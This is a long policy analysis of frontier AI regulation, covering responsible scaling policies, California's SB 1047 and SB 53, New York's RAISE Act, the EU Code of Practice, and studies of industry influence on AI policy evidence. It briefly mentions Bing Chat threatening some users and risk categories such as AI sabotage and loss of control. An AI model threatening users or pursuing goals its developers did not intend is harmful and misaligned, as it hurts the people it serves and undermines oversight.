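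Hermle and Leicht also opposed turning RSPs into law. They argued that legislators who start from a company's own document choose among mechanisms the company has already decided it can accept or avoid. Defenders say this secures the industry's cooperation, but Hermle and Leicht replied that democracies do not normally ask whether an industry wants to be regulated.

This is a version of Stigler's argument, with investors in the place of voters and lobbies, and like his it is overstated. Microsoft's power over OpenAI showed that a funder could defeat a board that had dismissed a popular chief executive with little explanation. A funder might respond differently to a pause that followed a published test result, particularly if releasing the model could expose both companies to lawsuits. Their theory also explains little about safeguards that are expensive but don't delay a launch, which companies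 may adopt for commercial reasons. But it does make a clear prediction about the most important promise, to stop scaling when safeguards are not ready, and that prediction doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

### Usefulness against feasibility

Akash Wasil and Carson Ezell had described the underlying problem in early 2023, before any lab had an RSP. They imagined a lab choosing between two standards. Under one, outsiders audit the lab every quarter, and it may not begin a large training run without strong evidence of safety. Under the other, it audits itself and reports anything it considers dangerous. The lab will prefer the second, which is less useful. A proposal's usefulness (the risk it would remove if adopted) therefore tends to trade off against its feasibility (the chance that anyone adopts it). They mentioned exceptions such as cybersecurity, which a selfish company also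 wants, but suspected that too many people were working on the more feasible, less useful proposals.

Invented numbers help show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a strict rule has a 10% chance of adoption and would remove 40 points of risk, while a modest rule has a 60% chance and would remove 5. On average, a campaign for the strict rule would remove 4 points of risk (10% of 40), and a campaign for the modest one would remove 3 (60% of 5).

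The strict campaign wins, but only if the modest one leaves no chance of the strict rule later. Call that remaining chance *q*. The modest campaign is then worth 3 + 40*q*, which exceeds 4 once *q* is more than 2.5%. So the modest campaign could destroy up to three quarters of the strict rule's original 10% chance and still come out ahead. (This adds the benefits of the two rules together. If the strict rule would simply replace the modest one, and the two chances are independent, the threshold rises only to 2.7%.)

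That result is sensitive to the inputs, though it appears to favor the defenders comfortably. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | Strict campaign | Modest campaign, if the strict rule never follows | Chance of the strict rule that the modest campaign must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 3 | 2.5% |
| The modest rule removes only 1 point of risk | 4 | 0.6 | 8.5% |
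| A strict rule that comes later removes only 20 points | 4 | 3 | 5% |
| A failed strict campaign still wins the modest rule a third of the time | 5.5 | 3 | 6.25% |
| The strict rule has only a 3% chance to begin with | 1.2 | 3 | None |

The last row shows the feasibility argument, that if strict rules have almost no chance of being adopted, modest ones are worth having even if they eliminate that chance. A critic can reject that estimate, or can accept it and argue that RSPs remove hardly any risk, as in the second row. In that case, the campaign for modest rules is worthwhile only if it barely lowers the chances of strict ones. Neither side had good evidence for its figures. Anderljung and colleagues cited polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported requiring a regulator's approval for certain AI systems. These results suggest that strict rules had a chance of winning public support,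 though polls are weak evidence of what Congress would do.

People also disagreed about whether modest rules lower *q* at all. Wasil and Ezell thought that weak standards might crowd out strong ones, because a lab that has just agreed to something is under less pressure to agree to more. *tlevin's shortform*, a 2024 forum post, described the opposite effect, a ratchet. Small reforms are hard to reverse, and each one makes the ideal policy look closer, whereas radical demands can make a whole movement look unreasonable. If a modest win raised the strict rule's chance from 10% to 15%, the modest campaign would be worth 9 points. If the win cut that chance to 1%, the modest campaign would be worth 3.4 points, and the strict campaign would have been better. tlevin based the claim on how effective people in Washington seemed to behave, and knew of little systematic evidence either way.

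### What each side predicted

The participants made claims that later events could test. Some were firm forecasts, and others were closer to hopes or warnings. METR, for instance, called its first two claims "realistic to hope" for.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few months, more than one developer will have a reasonably strong RSP | METR | Anthropic is still the only one in early 2024 |
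| Practice and outside criticism will improve the policies | METR | Later versions promise less |
| The ASL-3 measures may become binding within a year or two | Anthropic | No model comes near the level by September 2025, or the company relaxes the measures when one does |
| Once most labs accept a standard, governments will impose it on the rest | Hubinger | Most labs have policies and governments leave the others alone |
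| RSPs will make effective regulation more likely | Christiano | Officials or companies successfully cite RSPs as a reason not to legislate |
| Where there is strong political support for stricter rules, company practice will be treated as a minimum | Karnofsky | Legislators who have the votes for more settle for company practice |
| Competition will make companies slow to pause and quick to resume | Aguirre | A lab stops for long enough to lose ground to its rivals |
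| Companies will push for weak versions, and policymakers will accept them | Campos | A government sets limits that the companies opposed |
| Companies will drop their policies when these become inconvenient, and public pressure will not stop them | Hermle and Leicht | A lab bears a large cost to keep its promise, or has to restore one it dropped |
| Laws based on RSPs will be weaker than laws drafted independently | Hermle and Leicht | Legislators who start from a blank page get no further |

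Predictions about the companies' own conduct are the easiest to check, because the policies are public and have version numbers. Karnofsky's prediction is harder to check because it applies only where political support exists, and after a weak law passes, a defender can always say that the support was missing. Checking Christiano's requires comparing the real world with one in which nobody wrote an RSP. When defenders told Campos that the first policies were only a beginning, he set something like a deadline by asking for an example, from any industry, of voluntary standards becoming more ambitious within five years. He said that in aviation this had taken decades and a series of crashes. Karnofsky answered that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but that individual companies usually move faster.

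## From a vetoed bill to laws built on company frameworks, 2024–2025

In May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published the first scaling policy, 16 AI companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish safety frameworks too. They agreed to set risk thresholds, state which safeguards they would apply if a model crossed one, and follow their own frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. It places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine and says they probably reflect weeks of negotiation with the companies.

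Scaling policies spread quickly, as METR had hoped in 2023. Anthropic notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. But a company that broke the promise it made in Seoul faced no penalty. Gallagher recounts that xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and that the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline.

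By then California had already tried to put such documents into law, with much more force behind them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft, and make sure it could shut the model down promptly, all before training began. It barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

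The company would write its own protocol, as under the Seoul commitments, but the legal standard was reasonable care, which comes from negligence law. A court would decide whether the company had met that standard, and could consider how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company could fully follow a weak protocol and still break the law.

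SB 1047 would also have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. Calvin, whose employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bar for such an order was high but reachable. The bill was a constraint because a court could have blocked a release against a company's wishes, though nobody knows how readily judges would have done so.

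The fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and the fine for later violations could reach 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fines would be up to $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could seek them only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

### What the companies asked for

Wiener added that last limit in August 2024, after negotiations with the industry. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had said it could not support the bill as it stood. It proposed that the state require companies to publish a protocol but not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before a catastrophe, the state would mostly check that companies had a protocol, followed it and described it honestly. After one, a developer would share the liability if its protocol fell short of best practice and the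 shortfall had contributed to the disaster. Anthropic called this liability "the core of the proposal".

Its main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might write mistakes into law. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and its first use on a product launch still revealed many ambiguities.

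Wiener accepted some of these requests. By Calvin's account, the amendments abolished the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its most important tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Other amendments made the bill stricter: companies would have to publish their protocols instead of only filing them, and auditors would face binding rules and fines for lying. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, Wiener said the bill did not include everything Anthropic wanted but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments".

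On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He still worried about the audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that weapons risks were a national security matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. It also pointed to leading labs' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was roughly right, because OpenAI objected mainly to a state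 enforcing such rules at all. No amendment could have met that objection, so compromise could at most win over Anthropic.

The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The San Francisco Public Press describes ferocious pushback before the veto, with 165 companies and organisations registering their opposition.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

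### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The table compares the two bills with Anthropic's requests of July 2024. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

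| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | The same, with power to raise the threshold | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Quality of the protocol affects liability after a catastrophe | No new duty |
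| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Secure a model's weights instead of deleting them | Nothing |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No request | Optional; developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Who sets the standard | The courts, with guidance from a state agency | The company | The company |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute; damages; court orders | Narrow enforcement before harm, liability after it | Up to $1 million per violation |
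| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Employees who work on safety risks |

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53. The new law has the same computing-power threshold, its main duties apply to fewer developers, and it applies regardless of where a model is used. A defender could answer that narrow coverage matters less when the law mostly requires disclosure. Still, the clearest difference between the two is how much they require of companies.

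SB 53 matches most of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including the 15 days, but it leaves out the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Injured people can still sue under ordinary law. Amodei had warned Newsom in August 2024 that under transparency rules alone, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their declared practices but does not stop them from declaring weak ones, so on this point it is softer than what Anthropic had proposed a year earlier.

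The bill also became weaker during its last weeks in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Besides cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, they made these changes:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
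- They took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and replaced it with a yearly report to the legislature.
- They made companies' assessments of the risks from models used internally confidential.

Under another amendment, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

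Nobody has fully explained who asked for these cuts. Wiener's spokesman said they followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. He also said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked to the trade group TechNet. When the Public Press asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. Anthropic supported the bill, while the recorded opposition came mostly from trade associations. This is good evidence of industry influence, but it does not show that the frontier labs in particular got the audits removed.

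SB 53 does not fine companies for deaths, although the Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. The act fines companies for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaching their own frameworks. A developer that followed its framework and still contributed to a disaster would owe nothing under the act. The legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the bill's findings, which are not legally binding.

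SB 53 does improve some things. Amodei had pointed out that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their frameworks or test results, and the new law forbids this. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The law goes further than a model law that Anthropic proposed in 2025 by requiring companies to explain how they protect their models' weights. CSIS found that Anthropic's version was the only one of the nine without security measures.

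### New York, Europe and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. The Public Press reported that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 included fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and let state officials read most of the passages that companies had redacted from their safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December. CSIS reports that the first version of the bill required outside evaluation of models, but this requirement met fierce opposition and is not in the signed text. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. METR considers the act otherwise so similar to SB 53 that its guide to frontier AI rules does not discuss it separately.

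The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works differently because it is based on a binding law, the AI Act. The Act places duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and the Code describes one way to meet them. A company can refuse to sign, but according to METR's guide, it must then show the European Commission another adequate way to comply, for example by comparing its own measures with those in a code.

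The European rules cover more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, but they do not require outside evaluation. Of all these regimes, the EU's comes closest to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because the Commission, a public authority, can judge whether a company's own measures are good enough.

Illinois went further than California on audits. By June 2026 it had approved SB 315, which CSIS describes as similar to SB 53 except that it makes outside evaluation mandatory. A Michigan bill contained the same requirement, but CSIS thought the bill was far from passing and that the requirement might be dropped.

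### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), instead of simply submitting its RSP.

The FCF covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic says the framework describes how the company sorts models into risk tiers, approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company said the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and would describe what best practice should be as the technology changed. Anthropic also praised the law for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments.

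Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that the more detailed promises are now the ones without legal force. She argues that the FCF is much thinner than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them. She also argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the FCF, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. She expects other companies to copy this arrangement, since even the most safety-conscious lab has adopted it. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the RSP's promise to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

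The law permits a company to keep two documents, the legally required framework and a separate one for other commitments. The framework has to describe the company's approach to safeguards, but the law doesn't specify which safeguards it must contain. Companies also have a reason to promise less in the framework, because the attorney general can fine them for breaking any specific promise they make there. That is an honest reason for a company experimenting with ambitious commitments to put them in the separate document, but a company that wants to avoid commitments has the same reason to leave them out of the framework.

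But the separate document probably made less difference to the pause promise than Gallagher suggests. Anthropic could still have removed the promise if it had submitted the RSP as its legal framework. SB 53 would only have required it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic explained its decision publicly anyway. The RSP is also not entirely outside the law. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which would seem to cover a false claim to be following the RSP.

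Companies also interpret their own wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

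Under SB 53, only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, and the act provides for a fine but not for an order to withhold the model. The annual audits in SB 1047 would at least have made an outside auditor responsible for raising the question.

### Did these laws pass because they asked for little?

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, which supports the feasibility argument. In SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice" and concluded that the state should make reporting mandatory and consistent. Paul Christiano predicted in 2023 that scaling policies would make regulation easier to pass, and he seems to have been right about disclosure rules.

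The history of SB 1047 complicates this lesson. California's legislators voted for a duty of care, audits and large fines despite OpenAI's opposition, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislators voted for much larger fines than SB 53 allows. Holden Karnofsky's premise that legislatures mostly require what companies already do therefore describes the laws that took effect much better than what legislators were willing to pass. A campaign that ignores the governor's veto will still fail. But the veto was a narrower barrier than a general lack of political will, and Wiener's concessions to Anthropic in 2024 did not prevent it.

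Some defenders, such as Dean Ball, think flexible laws suit a fast-changing technology better, and are not just easier to pass. Gallagher reports his view that technologists, not "technocrats", should lead on standards. Anthropic's experience with the RSP supports him. In its July 2024 letter, the company compared safety protocols to "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into bad practices for years. Gallagher herself agrees that policymakers should probably not write the technical standards.

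Ball's point is an argument against a state telling companies which tests to run. It is a much weaker argument against SB 1047 as the legislature passed it, because a duty of reasonable care leaves the methods to the company and lets a court judge the result. Anthropic wanted liability for a similar reason, because it would encourage companies to find out what works. Someone can therefore agree with Ball about the pace of change and still think SB 53 is too weak. Amodei also thought in August 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and two years have now passed.

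Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, reject this compromise entirely. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they argue that weak regulation can do as much harm as none, because it legitimizes the industry's behaviour without changing it. They compare such regulation with Washington state's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which made audits optional. They also note that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months after Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential".

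Brennan and colleagues criticized Amodei's call for a national transparency standard in June 2025, before SB 53 took its final form. They agreed with him that disclosure was necessary and urgent, but most feared a federal law that required some disclosure and barred the states from requiring more. Their argument is strong against such a law, which would remove the chance to tighten the rules later. It is weaker against SB 53, which leaves California free to pass something stricter and did not stop Illinois from requiring outside evaluation. To show that SB 53 is as bad as no law, they would need evidence that it made legislators less willing to act. Illinois is some evidence against this, but one state is not enough to settle it.

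### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show that a weak rule can also do harm even when politics plays no part. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and pays to make it safe to some level. A second company adapts the system for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can pay to make it safer. The two share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both of them.

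In the simplest version of the model, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the product. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its revenue. The product's safety is then 1, and the developer's profit is 1 minus a cost of 0.25, or 0.75.

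Now suppose the regulator bars only the second company from selling a product with safety below 0.9. The product is already safer than that, but the rule allows the developer to do nothing. The second company must then add all 0.9 units itself, and it will, because it earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.81. The developer also earns 0.9, at no cost, which is better than 0.75. The product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

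A stricter minimum avoids this. If the regulator requires 1.2, the product reaches 1.2, and the developer has to contribute about 0.1 because the second company would otherwise lose money and withdraw.

A minimum of 0.3 for the developer alone changes nothing, because the developer already adds 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 raises the product's safety to 1.1. As long as the revenue split stays fixed, as it does in these examples, a weak rule on the developer cannot make the product less safe.

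Laufer and colleagues also model a more complex case, with one developer, three companies that adapt its system, and a choice between safety and performance. A minimum safety standard for the three adapters alone made two of the three products less safe. A standard for the developer alone made all three slightly safer, as did standards for the developer and adapters together.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on developers, so the backfiring result is not an argument against them, although the paper's title may suggest otherwise. The result also gives them little support, because the model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and strictly punish anyone below the minimum, while SB 53 sets no minimum. The model also leaves out lobbying and later legislation, so it can't be used to test AI Now's claim that weak laws make a company's conduct look legitimate. It is more relevant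 to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people use a system. If a state moved the duties from developers to the hospitals and banks that use their systems, and set weak requirements, developers might do less to make those systems safe.

### Pre-emption and the position in late 2026

A federal law could still override all the American rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and SB 1047 had a similar clause. SB 53 pre-empts any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

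In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. The Trump administration then tried other ways to curb those laws, according to CSIS. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt "cumbersome" state laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. This is very close to the outcome Brennan and colleagues had feared, with even less disclosure. Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026, although by then the federal government had begun to intervene in particular model releases.

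SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York enacted RAISE in December 2025. In Europe, the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, while the Seoul commitments remain voluntary. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly, anonymised report on the AI incidents it has reviewed. By that date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change which developers SB 53 covers, but only the legislature can make the change.

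## Studies of how companies shape the evidence for AI policy, 2024–2026

The record of SB 53 shows what legislators cut from the bill, but not who persuaded them to cut it. Several groups of researchers have tried to document company influence on AI policy more systematically. A complete case for capture needs evidence that companies had an opportunity to influence policy, that they succeeded, and that the public ended up worse off. The studies published since 2024 provide strong evidence of opportunity, but much weaker evidence that companies succeeded or that the public was harmed.

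### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff, a foundation's grantmakers and four European experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a table of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

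| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own voluntary policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
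| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to famous technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

The top row comes closest to the charge that governance research accommodates frontier labs. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's RSP and the 2023 White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues added that this is not necessarily harmful. The former staffer said that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

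The same staffer described how companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change sides. If that is the main mechanism, comparing a researcher's views before and after a grant would not reveal the companies' influence, because the views never changed. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of people at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and learning that a large share had.

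The numbers in the table count interviews, so they don't measure how much policy changed through each channel. Showing interviewees a list of forms of influence also invites them to think of examples, and the study deliberately left out influence that benefits the public. Similarly, Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, which is good evidence that industry had the opportunity to influence policy but doesn't show what the lobbyists achieved.

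Most of the experts did not think industry had yet captured American AI policy. There was little to capture in early 2024, when no general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest required. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than seven interviews. Without some agreement on goals, nobody can show that a policy outcome is bad. Wei and colleagues also warn that premature accusations of capture can backfire, citing research on Boston, where such accusations helped justify deregulating taxis and similar services.

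### Are evaluations too new to legislate on?

Yew and Judge examine one form of agenda-setting in detail, the argument that evaluations are rigorous enough for voluntary commitments but too new for binding law. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that companies can use software to reduce the burden of the law. File-sharing networks, for example, were designed to stay out of copyright law's reach. Companies can also try to change the law, which in Wu's account they do mostly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can now use evaluations to change the law too. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

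These studies rely mostly on quotations from AI companies. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the evaluation of AI risks was "nascent", and Dario Amodei made the same point in Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047. In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI described its evaluations as "science-backed" and Anthropic wrote that tests could provide "strong evidence" about a model's abilities. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for some of the research by helping to finance the AI Safety Fund, whose first grants went to independent researchers working on topics such as evaluation.

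Companies sometimes rely on tests that they also consider immature. Anthropic's scaling policy already relied on evaluations in September 2023, a year before Amodei's letter. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for an ability on which some of its safeguards depended. The companies may also have changed their minds as the tests improved, since their modest statements come from 2023 and 2024 and their confident ones from 2025.

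This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a company can replace a bad test much faster than a legislature can amend a bad statute. But a binding law need not name any test. SB 1047, for example, proposed a duty of reasonable care. Yew and Judge are therefore right to question the inference that commitments should be voluntary because the science is immature. Anthropic did not fully draw that inference, since it asked for legal liability after a catastrophe.

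In 2025, California and New York made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers but let the companies choose the tests and thresholds. Yew and Judge would expect companies to get that choice, but if the argument about evaluations worked as well as their paper suggests, the frameworks should have stayed voluntary. Nobody knows whether legislators would have set thresholds themselves if the companies had called the science mature.

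The paper contains one case of a law providing what a company had asked for. In 2021 Google asked the EU to keep open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final act exempts open-source systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk uses. But others wanted this too, and an exemption can also help universities and small developers.

The harm Yew and Judge have in mind is that stricter laws never pass, which is much harder to observe than a faulty test. They do not say that evaluations fail.

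### When a demand for evidence delays regulation

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues argue that setting the standard of proof too high can prevent regulators from ever getting the evidence. They invite readers to guess the sources of three unattributed quotations, which come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

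The similar wording of the three proves little, because someone who honestly thought the evidence was thin would use the same words. Casper and colleagues also have testimony from inside the tobacco industry. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They have no comparable testimony from an AI company.

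Their stronger argument is that the available evidence is skewed, so that waiting for more of it is not a neutral choice:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some effects are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people remain.
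- A disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

They then distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how developers do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to move quickly on rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government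 institute to study AI safety. California later adopted at least five of the measures, in full or in part, through SB 53.

Judged by whether they can change a release decision, most of the 15 measures accommodate frontier labs. Casper and colleagues argue that the measures are a light burden, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to some of the most demanding ones. They also expect the information the measures produce to lead to stricter rules if it justifies them. These are two of the main steps in the feasibility argument, made here by researchers who are deeply suspicious of industry.

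One of their measures has more force because it would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. A company with unusually weak precautions could then lose a lawsuit over them. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted this measure. SB 1047 would have allowed such comparisons, but SB 53 does not provide for them.

### Undisclosed company ties, and a partial reply

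Casper and colleagues also accuse some advocates of evidence-based policy of hiding conflicts of interest. Their example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement published on 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. It argued that evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Its 17 authors listed only university and research institute affiliations, but five also had roles in companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which.

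The complaint about disclosure is fair, because a legislator reading the statement could not take these interests into account. But it does not establish that the interests influenced the text. The other 12 authors, whom Casper and colleagues do not accuse of hiding anything, signed it too. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency, reports of harm after release and perhaps a registry of capable models, which resemble items on their critics' list. Casper and colleagues acknowledge some of this but object that the statement gave regulators no particular role.

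The closest thing to a reply was an article published in *Science* in July 2025, which all 17 authors wrote with three new ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, told the institute that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance", and that policy should help produce evidence faster. The article recommended that governments require companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It did not repeat the call for a high evidentiary standard, and it listed several authors' company positions. Bommasani and his co-author Dawn Song had discussed the subject with the critics before the critics published, so the article may reflect those discussions.

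The critics' main idea also reached California's government. Fei-Fei Li, the co-founder of World Labs and one of the five authors with company ties, helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), accepts prediction as well as observed harm as a basis for policy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, had praised the draft for its "evidence-seeking policy", citing Casper and colleagues. At least in this case, company ties did not stop researchers from endorsing an argument against delay. A sceptic could reply that disclosure rules were also the mildest on offer.

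### What company researchers study

Companies can also shape the evidence by choosing which questions to investigate. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. They call these papers "governance research", but most are technical, so the study's results are only indirectly relevant to proposals for laws or scaling policies.

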